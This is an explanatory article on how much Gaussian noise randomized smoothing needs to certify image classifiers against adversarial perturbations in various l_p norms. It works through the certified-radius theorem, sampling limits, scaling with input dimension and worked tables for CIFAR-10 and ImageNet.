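# How much Gaussian noise randomized smoothing needs to certify robustness in l_p norms

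## What does Gaussian randomized smoothing guarantee?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small malicious changes in its input. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Gaussian smoothing draws the noise for each coordinate independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The vote share of the winning class then determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. A larger σ can extend that distance, but it also obscures the content of the input.

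The amount of noise needed for a given level of protection depends on how one measures the size of a change to the input and, under some measures, on the input's number of coordinates. The results for all of these measures start from one theorem about Euclidean distance, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

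### Perturbations and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a 32×32 image has 3,072 values and a 224×224 image has 150,528. The length of this list is the input dimension, d. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

An adversarial perturbation is a list v, of the same length as an image x, that an adversary adds to x to change the classifier's answer, usually while x + v still looks like x to a person. Researchers described such perturbations in neural networks in 2013, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still describe modern classifiers as sensitive to small changes. Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness, and *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) cites work in which imperceptible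 noise in an image's background changed the answers.

A norm gives "small" an exact meaning. The l_p norm of v is (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), and for p = ∞ it is the largest |v_i|. Take a perturbation of three coordinates, v = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2):

- its l_1 norm is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5;
- its l_2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3;
- its l_∞ norm is 0.2.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the adversary's perturbation may have. An l_∞ budget of 0.2 would permit this v, but an l_2 budget of 0.2 would not. The choice of norm is therefore part of the robustness claim, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, because an l_∞ limit allows many tiny changes at once, while an l_2 limit restricts their combined Euclidean length. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation with an l_2 norm of 1 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels,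 the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. Searching for such a perturbation and failing to find one is not a proof, because the search may have been too weak, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that seemed robust. Smoothing's certificates are sound but incomplete, so an image that the procedure declines to certify may still be safe.

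### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier, which may be a neural network of any design. The noise vector η consists of d independent Gaussian draws, each with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on x + η. The probability of that top class is p_A, and the probability of the runner-up is p_B. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below 1, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse.

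The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns the same class at x + v as at x for every perturbation v whose l_2 norm is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. The probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives a simpler radius, never larger than the first:

R = σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The confidence factor z is about 1.28 when the base classifier returns the top class on 90% of noisy copies and about 2.33 when it does so on 99%. With σ = 0.5, the certified l_2 radii are 0.64 and 1.16.

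The theorem holds for any base classifier, deterministic or random, and requires no access to the network's internals. Most other certification methods use the architecture and weights, and in 2019 none of them scaled to full-size photographs. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for Gaussian smoothing with inequalities from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues had proved one with tools from information theory. Both guarantees give smaller radii for the same vote shares than this theorem does.

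Useful certificates depend on how the base classifier is trained. A network that has seen only clean images often misclassifies noisy ones, which leaves p_A low and the radius small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ used for smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares base classifiers with and without such training on two standard photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes), and the certificates are much worse without it.

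### Why the radius is σz

The two-class case is enough to show the argument. If an image x has top class A, its noisy copies x + η form a Gaussian cloud centred on x. An adversary who adds a perturbation v to the image shifts the cloud by v without changing its shape. All we know about the base classifier f is that it assigns A to a share p_A > 1/2 of the original cloud. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer if f also assigns A to more than half of the shifted cloud. The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier that assigns A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud among all those that assign A to a share p_A of the original.

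1. *Compare the two clouds point by point.* At a point u, divide the density of the shifted cloud by the density of the original. The squared terms in u cancel, which leaves exp(v·(u − x)/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends on u only through v·(u − x), which measures how far u lies from x in the direction of v. It rises steadily in that direction.

2. *Build the candidate for the worst classifier.* Let H be the half-space of points u with v·(u − x) ≤ σ‖v‖₂z, and let the candidate return A exactly on H. The boundary of H is a flat surface perpendicular to v. Under the original cloud, v·η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖v‖₂, so H has probability Φ(z) = p_A, as required.

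3. *Show that no other classifier does worse.* Suppose another classifier returns A on some region S, also with probability at least p_A under the original cloud. Remove the points that S and H share. What remains of S lies outside H, where the density ratio is above its value at the boundary, and what remains of H lies where the ratio is at or below that value. Under the original cloud the leftover of S has at least as much probability as the leftover of H. Moving to the shifted cloud multiplies the first by a larger factor than the second, so S still has at least as much probability as H.

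4. *Compute the worst case.* The shift carries the cloud a distance ‖v‖₂ towards the boundary of H, or ‖v‖₂/σ standard deviations. The shifted cloud therefore gives H the probability Φ(z − ‖v‖₂/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖v‖₂ < σz.

Step 3 is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which gives the best way to tell from one observation which of two distributions produced it. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains the intuition using the least robust model, which assigns class A to the points that are likely around the clean input and unlikely around the perturbed one. If p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of l_2 norm 0.5 shifts the noise distribution by one standard deviation, and the probability of class A stays at least Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 61%. This lower bound falls to one half at norm 0.64, which is the certified radius.

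The formula does not depend on d because only the component of the noise along v affects the density ratio in the proof, and that component has standard deviation σ for every d.

With more than two classes, the same argument bounds the probabilities of both the top class and its rivals. The top class has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖₂/σ), and any rival has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖₂/σ). The top class therefore stays the most probable as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the general radius.

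### Only an l_2 ball

The second theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that the radius R in their first theorem is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities alone. Suppose p_A + p_B ≤ 1. For every perturbation v with l_2 norm greater than R, some base classifier has these class probabilities at x, but its smoothed classifier returns a different class at x + v. The half-space construction gives such a base classifier, which returns A on a half-space on the side away from v and the runner-up on a second half-space on the side toward v. Under the noise at x + v, the runner-up is then more probable than A.

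The set of perturbations that Gaussian smoothing can certify from p_A and p_B is therefore exactly the l_2 ball of radius R (leaving aside its surface). A certificate for l_∞ or any other norm requires every perturbation allowed to the adversary to lie inside this ball. For norms with p above 2, the radius of the largest l_p ball that fits depends on the dimension.

The certified ball is the largest that holds for every base classifier consistent with the votes, so a particular network may be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case on a line, with σ = 1. Their base classifier returns class 1 everywhere except between −0.613 and 0.613. Wherever the Gaussian is centered, at most 46% of it falls in that interval, so the smoothed classifier always returns class 1 and no perturbation can change its prediction. Yet at the origin p_A is only 54% and the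 certified radius is 0.1. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states that the Neyman–Pearson certificate is the tightest one given only the prediction probability. A method that measures something more about the base classifier may certify a larger radius.

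### From counts to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use two separate batches of noise. They use the first, of 100 draws, only to guess the top class. In the second, usually of n = 100,000 draws, they count the number of times k that the base classifier returns that class. From k, the procedure computes a lower bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σz, with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that sampling error produces a false certificate for a given image is therefore at most α.

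The usual lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which k or more successes in n trials have probability α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives it explicitly as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that the base classifier returns "dog" on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. The raw share is 0.99, and the lower bound is 0.9890. Then z = Φ⁻¹(0.9890) ≈ 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57. The raw share would have given z = 2.33, so the uncertainty of sampling costs little here. The same calculation for other counts gives:

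| Votes for the top class, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | z | Certified l_2 radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 0.95 |

The count must include every draw. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and report vote shares among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting these shares into the formula can give false certificates. If a filter removes 90% of the copies and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the theorem applies to the probability that a copy is kept and assigned to that class, which is only 0.09. In the paper's one-dimensional counterexample, with σ = 1, a filter keeps only predictions made with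 more than 90% confidence. At a point 0.1 from the decision boundary, the leading class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. The formula converts this share into a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes well within that radius. The formula is valid for filtered votes when the set of retained points is convex. For any fixed filter, shares of all the draws can still be used to compute a valid radius.

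*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) also emphasises that setting p_B to 1 − p_A certifies nothing when p_A is at or below one half, whereas the two-class-probability formula may still give a positive radius. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, for instance, it gives 0.58σ. Cohen and colleagues accepted this limitation because they found that the votes missing from the top class usually went to a single runner-up, which makes 1 − p_A a fair estimate of p_B. Bounding p_B separately also requires controlling the error for many classes at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, so each bound on ImageNet has to hold with a failure rate of one in a million. Delattre and colleagues make the correction smaller by grouping the classes that rarely appear.

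Predicting a class takes far fewer samples than certifying the prediction. To predict, Cohen and colleagues draw perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and return the most common class only if its lead over the second passes a statistical test. An adversary can exploit this test with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may leave the top class with barely more than half the votes. The sampled classifier will then often abstain, even though the exact smoothed classifier still returns the right class.

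### The cap at about 3.8σ

The last row of the table gives the largest radius that the standard procedure can certify. Even if the base classifier returns the same class on every noisy copy, n samples are not enough to prove that p_A equals 1. If the true probability were p, all n draws would agree with probability p^n, which equals α when p = α^(1/n). This is the highest lower bound on p_A that sampling can give. For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, it is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives z ≈ 3.81 and a radius of about 3.8σ.

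The cap rises very slowly with the number of samples, because the tail of a Gaussian shrinks so fast that each further step in z takes many times more samples. At the same α, 1,000 samples allow 2.46σ, 10,000 allow 3.20σ and a million allow 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ requires roughly 10⁵ samples, and their formula gives about 218,000. Even at the standard setting, they needed 110 seconds in 2019 to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider even 2,000 runs of the network per input too much computation for many uses.

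In experiments, certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the cap. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 25% of test images at radius 0.75 and for none at radius 1.0, because the cap is 3.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.95. Their summary table mistakenly lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for radius 2.0 on ImageNet, although the cap at that noise level is 1.91. Their detailed results show that the table should list σ = 1.

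*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) attributes the cliff to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is stricter than necessary for probabilities near 1. Voráček adds a random draw to the calculation so that the failure rate is exactly α, and proves that no valid bound can do better. The gain is modest when all 100,000 samples agree, where the median draw raises z from 3.81 to about 3.84.

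The cap on the certified radius implies a minimum σ. Under the standard procedure, certifying an l_2 radius of 1 requires σ of at least 1/3.81 ≈ 0.26, even if the base classifier never errs under the noise. A classifier that is right on 90% of noisy copies needs σ of about 0.79 for the same radius.

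## How much noise does a given l_p budget require?

To certify a budget in any norm, the certified l_2 radius σz must exceed the l_2 norm of every perturbation the budget allows. The required noise therefore depends on how large the l_2 norm can be when the l_p norm is at most ε.

### The longest perturbation in an l_p ball

The case p = ∞ is the simplest. The adversary may change each of the d coordinates by up to ε, so an allowed perturbation has the largest l_2 norm, √(dε²) = ε√d, when it changes every coordinate by the full ε. These perturbations are the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by the same amount, up to sign, is called a flat perturbation.

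For finite p above 2, the bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which limits a sum of products by the product of two norms. Applied to the sum of |v_i|² × 1, with exponents p/2 and p/(p−2), it gives

Σ|v_i|² ≤ (Σ|v_i|^p)^(2/p) · d^(1−2/p).

Taking square roots gives ‖v‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2−1/p)·‖v‖_p, with equality when all the |v_i| are equal. The flat perturbation with entries ±ε·d^(−1/p) has l_p norm ε and l_2 norm ε·d^(1/2−1/p), so this is the largest l_2 norm possible within an l_p budget of ε.

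For p ≤ 2, an allowed perturbation v has l_2 norm at most ε, and changing a single coordinate by ε reaches this bound. Every ratio |v_i|/ε is at most 1, so squaring it gives no more than raising it to the power p. Hence Σ(|v_i|/ε)² ≤ Σ(|v_i|/ε)^p ≤ 1, which gives the bound.

An example with four coordinates and a budget of 1 shows the difference. Under l_1, the adversary can use (1, 0, 0, 0), which has l_2 length 1, while the flat perturbation (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) has length only ½. Under l_4, the flat perturbation has entries of 0.71 and length 1.41. Under l_∞, it is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2.

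### The scaling law

The two cases combine into one formula. The largest l_2 norm in the l_p ball is ε·d^max(0, 1/2−1/p), so the noise level must satisfy

σ ≥ ε·d^max(0, 1/2−1/p) / z.

Strictly, σ must be slightly larger than this, because the theorem covers only l_2 norms below σz. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) write the same relation for p ≥ 2 as a certified radius, with ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) in place of z. If σ and the vote shares stay fixed as d grows, the certified l_∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d.

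The condition on σ is sufficient because it places the whole l_p ball inside the certified l_2 ball. For Gaussian noise, it is also necessary if the certificate uses only the class probabilities. If σ is smaller than the formula requires and p is at least 2, the flat perturbation has an l_2 norm greater than σz, so the second theorem of Cohen and colleagues rules out certifying it. For p below 2, the same argument works with a perturbation that changes only one coordinate.

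For a flat perturbation, the worst-case classifier is very simple. If the perturbation brightens every coordinate, the classifier adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Take an l_∞ budget of 8/255 and σ = 0.5. In any one coordinate the noise is about 16 times as large as the perturbation. In the total, however, the d small changes all add up, while the random draws mostly cancel:

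- For a 32×32 colour image, the perturbation shifts the total by 96 and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 28. The shift is 3.5 standard deviations.
- For a 224×224 colour image, the shift is 4,722 and the standard deviation is 194. The shift is 24 standard deviations.

The shift grows in proportion to d, while the noise in the total grows only as √d. Their ratio is ε√d/σ, and z has to exceed it. Kumar and colleagues use flat perturbations and classifiers based on such totals to study other noise distributions too.

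Restricting the adversary to valid images, with every value between 0 and 1, does not reduce the noise required when p is at least 2. The adversary can brighten dark pixels and darken light ones, so the flat perturbation keeps every pixel in range as long as each change is at most one half. Its length is the same as before.

The formula gives the same σ for l_1 budgets as for l_2 budgets. The l_1 ball is much smaller than the l_2 ball of the same radius, but its corners lie on the surface of the l_2 ball, and the certificate has to cover them. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore use a single closed-form bound for both norms. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove a tight l_1 radius for a family of noise distributions with independent coordinates, and for Gaussian noise this radius is also σz.

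*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiably robust networks, explains that applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's probability under the noise gives a quantity z that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l_2 distance, whatever the base classifier. For p ≥ 2, z can therefore change by up to d^(1/2−1/p)/σ per unit of l_p distance. A perturbation that uses the full budget ε can lower z by up to ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/σ, and the smoothed classifier keeps its answer if z stays positive.

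A stronger guarantee requires more noise. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the top class keeps a margin over its rivals, so that an adversary cannot force the sampled classifier to abstain. If the top class must keep at least 60% of the probability after the attack, the denominator in the formula becomes z − 0.25, since Φ⁻¹(0.6) ≈ 0.25. At p_A = 0.9, this raises the required σ by about a quarter for every norm and dimension.

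### The requirement at two image sizes

The table gives the required σ as a multiple of ε for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 coordinates) and a standard ImageNet input (150,528 coordinates). "At the cap" means z = 3.81, the sampling limit when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer.

| p | Growth with d | d = 3,072, p_A = 0.9 | d = 3,072, at the cap | d = 150,528, p_A = 0.9 | d = 150,528, at the cap |
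|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.78ε | 0.26ε | 0.78ε | 0.26ε |
| 2 | none | 0.78ε | 0.26ε | 0.78ε | 0.26ε |
| 3 | d^(1/6) | 2.98ε | 1.00ε | 5.69ε | 1.91ε |
| 4 | d^(1/4) | 5.81ε | 1.95ε | 15.4ε | 5.17ε |
| ∞ | d^(1/2) | 43.2ε | 14.5ε | 303ε | 102ε |

The larger image has 49 times as many coordinates, so the required σ rises by a factor of 7 for l_∞, about 2.6 for l_4 and about 1.9 for l_3.

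A base classifier that handles noise better lowers the required σ only to a limited extent. Raising the top class's share of the votes from 90% to 100% divides σ by three, while the dimension multiplies it by 388 for an l_∞ budget at the larger input size.

Some rows describe more demanding tasks than others. An l_∞ budget of 0.1 lets the adversary change every pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, whereas an l_1 budget of 0.1 allows only that much change in total across the whole image.

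### l_∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255

Researchers usually state l_∞ budgets in brightness levels out of 255. The calculation for 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image goes as follows:

1. The budget is ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, and √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The longest allowed perturbation has an l_2 norm of 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.
2. At the sampling cap, σ must be at least 1.74/3.81 ≈ 0.46.
3. If the base classifier gets 90% of the noisy copies right, σ must be at least 1.74/1.28 ≈ 1.36.

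For the ImageNet input, √150,528 ≈ 388 and the l_2 radius is 12.2, so the two values of σ are 3.2 and 9.5. The budget of 2/255 is a quarter as large, so the radius and both values of σ are also divided by four.

| l_∞ budget | d | l_2 radius to certify | σ at the cap | σ at p_A = 0.99 | σ at p_A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 2/255 | 150,528 | 3.04 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.37 |
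| 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 9.5 |

A σ of 9.5 is nine and a half times the full range of a pixel. Even the value at the cap is more than three times that range, and it holds only if the base classifier never errs on such noisy inputs.

With a smaller σ, the base classifier must predict the top class with higher probability under noise. For an l_∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a σ of 1 needs a lower bound on p_A of 95.9%, and a σ of 0.5 needs 99.975%. A σ of 0.25 cannot work with 100,000 samples, because the largest l_2 radius it can certify is 0.95, which is below the radius required.

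Researchers have certified the smaller budget on CIFAR-10 in this way. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, trained for an l_2 radius of 0.435, which is 2/255 times √3,072. They smoothed with σ = 0.12, certified l_2 radii and divided them by √d, as Salman and colleagues had done earlier. At that noise level the l_2 radius is capped at 0.457, only slightly above the 0.435 they needed. Under the standard sampling bound, the certificate reaches 2/255 only if at most three of 100,000 noisy copies get a different answer.

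On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 1 for their largest l_2 radii. With their sample count, this noise level certifies an l_∞ radius of at most 3.81/388, or about 2.5/255. Certifying 8/255 at the same noise level would require a z of 12.2, which would take roughly 3 × 10³⁴ noisy copies of the image even if the base classifier returned the same class on all of them.

### A version in terms of the score gap

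The formula above takes p_A as given. Blum and colleagues instead look for a noise distribution that protects every input whose score gap exceeds some value γ. The score gap is the difference between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, p_A − p_B. They use the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. If the TV between the noise and its shifted copy is small, the shift can't change any classifier's class probabilities by much.

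Their Corollary B.3 (Corollary 20 in the journal version) says that the choice

σ = (9/2)·(ε/γ)·d^(1/2−1/p), for p ≥ 2,

keeps the TV at or below γ for every perturbation with l_p norm up to ε. The proof takes two steps. Hölder's inequality bounds the l_2 norm of the perturbation by ε·d^(1/2−1/p). A general theorem then bounds the TV between the two Gaussians by 9/2 times ‖v‖₂/σ.

The growth with d is the same as in the scaling law, but the constant is far too large for this use. The constant comes from *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018), which covers Gaussians with any means and covariances. No closed form for the distance is known in that general case, so the paper proves upper and lower bounds that agree within a constant factor. For two Gaussians that differ only by a small shift, the upper bound is 900 times the lower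 one.

Smoothing needs only this special case, and it has an exact formula. The event that best separates the two noise clouds is the half-space of points closer to the original centre than to the shifted one. Its boundary lies halfway between the centres, at a distance of ‖v‖₂/2 from each. The original cloud gives this half-space the probability Φ(‖v‖₂/2σ), and the shifted cloud gives it 1 minus that amount. The difference is

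TV = 2Φ(‖v‖₂/2σ) − 1.

For small shifts this is close to ‖v‖₂/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4·‖v‖₂/σ, and it never exceeds that value. A noise level of 0.4·(ε/γ)·d^(1/2−1/p) is therefore enough to keep the TV at or below γ, and for small γ almost that much is necessary. The constant 9/2 is about 11 times larger. A sharper one-dimensional bound, which *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) takes from later work by Devroye and colleagues, comes close to the exact value. For equal variances, it limits the TV to half the shift in standard deviations, which gives a constant of 0.5. The one-dimensional bound applies because the two Gaussians differ only along v.

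A TV of at most γ is still not enough to certify every input with a score gap of γ. If the TV is t, the perturbation can move probability t from the top class to the runner-up, shrinking the gap by 2t. Blum and colleagues prove that the predicted class cannot change if the gap exceeds twice the TV. A gap of γ therefore requires a TV of about γ/2, which for small γ doubles the noise to 0.8·(ε/γ)·d^(1/2−1/p). They also prove that any noise protecting every input with a gap above γ must keep the TV at or below γ. Corollary B.3 shows that Gaussian noise can meet this necessary condition with nearly the least possible growth in d, but it does not provide a method for certifying images.

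For Gaussian noise, the factor of two is exact at every γ. For a fixed gap p_A − p_B = γ, the certified radius is smallest when the two probabilities are symmetric around one half, because Φ⁻¹ rises most slowly there. Then p_A = (1 + γ)/2 and z = Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2), so certifying every input with this gap requires σ ≥ ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/z. Keeping the exact TV at or below γ requires half that σ.

The table compares these conditions for an l_∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With two classes, a gap of 0.8 corresponds to p_A = 0.9, and a gap of 0.1 to p_A = 0.55.

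| Condition | σ for γ = 0.8 | σ for γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TV at most γ, exact formula | 0.68 | 6.9 |
| Every input with gap γ certified, exact radius | 1.36 | 13.8 |
| TV at most γ/2, exact formula | 1.66 | 13.9 |
| TV at most γ, constant 9/2 | 9.8 | 78 |
| TV at most γ/2, constant 9/2 | 19.6 | 156 |

The second row agrees with the scaling law. The third is slightly higher when the gap is large, because the TV argument uses the most harmful event for every vote share, while the exact radius depends on the actual vote share. With many classes, a radius based only on the gap can also be smaller than the certifiable radius. In the earlier example, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10 give a gap of 0.35 and a radius of 0.58σ, but the largest radius guaranteed for every input with that gap is 0.45σ.

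### Is there a threshold at p = 2?

Blum and colleagues describe a "phase transition" at p = 2. For p ≤ 2, the noise in each coordinate can stay constant as the dimension d grows, but for p > 2 it must grow with d. This matches the scaling law if ε is held fixed. The change is gradual, however, because the exponent 1/2 − 1/p rises continuously from zero as p increases past 2. At p = 2.1, the dimension multiplies the required σ by only 1.2 for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for ImageNet.

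The same ε allows different changes per coordinate in different norms. A perturbation that changes all d coordinates of an image by c has an l_p norm of c·d^(1/p). This equals c at every image size when p = ∞, but grows with d when p is finite, so a fixed finite-p budget allows a smaller change per coordinate in a larger image. An l_2 budget of 1 lets the adversary change every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 4.6 brightness levels, but every coordinate of an ImageNet input by only 0.66. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this when they call a fixed l_2 radius "less impressive" for a 224×224 image than for a 56×56 one.

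The alternative is to fix the change per pixel at c, which gives a budget of ε = c·d^(1/p). This choice is natural when the same picture appears at several resolutions. If each pixel becomes a k×k block of identical pixels, d grows by a factor of k². The enlarged perturbation looks the same, but its l_p norm grows by a factor of k^(2/p), as does d^(1/p).

Substituting this budget into the scaling law gives, for every p ≥ 2,

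σ ≥ c·d^(1/p)·d^(1/2−1/p)/z = c√d/z.

For p ≥ 2, the required σ does not depend on p. With c = 8/255 and p_A = 0.9, it is 1.36 for CIFAR-10 and 9.5 for ImageNet, whether the budget is in l_2, l_4 or l_∞. Below p = 2, the required σ grows even faster with d, because the adversary can put the larger budget on a single coordinate, so σ must be at least c·d^(1/p)/z.

| p | Growth of σ with ε fixed | Growth of σ with a fixed change per pixel |
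|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | d |
| 1.5 | none | d^(2/3) |
| 2 | none | d^(1/2) |
| 4 | d^(1/4) | d^(1/2) |
| ∞ | d^(1/2) | d^(1/2) |

The entries for p below 2 in the last column cover the whole l_p ball, including images with pixel values outside the valid range. For c = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the l_1 budget is 96, but pixel values range from 0 to 1, so no single value can change by 96. If no coordinate changes by more than 1, then |v_i|² ≤ |v_i|^p, and the l_2 norm of the perturbation is at most c^(p/2)·√d. In the l_1 example, this lowers the maximum l_2 norm from 96 to 9.8, which corresponds to moving about 96 coordinates from one extreme to the other. The required σ at p_A = 0.9 falls from 75 to at most 7.7. For valid images and a fixed change per pixel, σ therefore never needs to grow faster than √d, although the constant is larger for p below 2.

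The appropriate convention depends on the adversary. A fixed l_1 budget suits an adversary who can alter a few pixel values, however large the image, while a fixed change per pixel suits one who can alter the whole image slightly. Against the second adversary, an l_2 certificate with a fixed radius gives less protection as resolution increases. Keeping the protection constant requires σ to grow as √d, as it does for l_∞.

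## How long is the noise vector compared with the image?

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate of the noise vector η. Images have many coordinates, so η is far longer than σ. Blum and colleagues measure noise by the square of this length and argue that in high dimension the required noise will overwhelm the image.

### The expected length

The expected l_2 norm of the noise vector is

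E‖η‖₂ = σ√2·Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. *Fluctuations of nodal sets on the 3-torus and general cancellation phenomena* (2020), a mathematics paper, includes a short derivation. For σ = 1, the length r has a probability density proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−r²/2). The first factor comes from the surface area of a sphere of radius r, which grows with r, and the second from the bell curve, which falls. Multiplying by r and integrating gives the same integral as for the total probability, but with d + 1 in place of d, and the ratio of the two integrals is the formula.

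For images, σ√d is a very good approximation of the noise vector η's expected length. Each squared coordinate has mean σ², so the squared length has mean σ²d. The mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean (Jensen's inequality), so E‖η‖₂ ≤ σ√d.

The formula for the expected length gives a lower bound. Let m_d be the expected length in d dimensions at σ = 1. The gamma functions cancel in the product m_(d−1)·m_d, leaving d − 1. Adding a coordinate can only lengthen a vector, so m_d is the larger factor and must exceed √(d−1). The expected length therefore lies between σ√(d−1) and σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1, these bounds are 55.417 and 55.426.

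### Why the length hardly varies

The variance of the length is σ²d minus the square of the expected length, so by the bounds above, it is less than σ² in every dimension. As d grows, the standard deviation of the length approaches σ/√2 ≈ 0.71σ. This is because each squared coordinate has variance 2σ⁴, so the squared length has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d), and a small change in the squared length changes the length by about that amount divided by 2σ√d.

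| d | Expected length | σ√d | Standard deviation of the length | As a share of the expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80σ | 1σ | 0.60σ | 76% |
| 10 | 3.08σ | 3.16σ | 0.70σ | 23% |
| 100 | 9.98σ | 10σ | 0.71σ | 7.1% |
| 3,072 | 55.4σ | 55.4σ | 0.71σ | 1.3% |
| 150,528 | 388σ | 388σ | 0.71σ | 0.18% |

At σ = 1, about 95% of noise vectors for a CIFAR-10 image have lengths between 54.0 and 56.8. For an ImageNet input, the range is 386.6 to 389.4. Nearly all noisy copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. The noise density is highest at the centre, but the region near the centre has so little volume that draws rarely land there.

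The certified ball is well inside this shell. When p_A = 0.9, its radius is 1.28σ, while the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 55σ from the original. In practice, none of the 100,000 copies used for a certificate lies within the certified radius.

### The length at the required noise level

The required σ for p ≥ 2 is ε·d^(1/2−1/p)/z. Multiplying by √d gives the length of the noise:

E‖η‖₂ ≈ ε·d^(1−1/p)/z.

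For an l_∞ budget, the noise vector's length grows linearly with d. For p ≤ 2, σ need not grow with d, so the length is ε√d/z. The next table gives the length as a multiple of ε when p_A = 0.9.

| p | Growth of the length with d | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d^(1/2) | 43ε | 303ε |
| 3 | d^(2/3) | 165ε | 2,210ε |
| 4 | d^(3/4) | 322ε | 5,960ε |
| ∞ | d | 2,400ε | 117,000ε |

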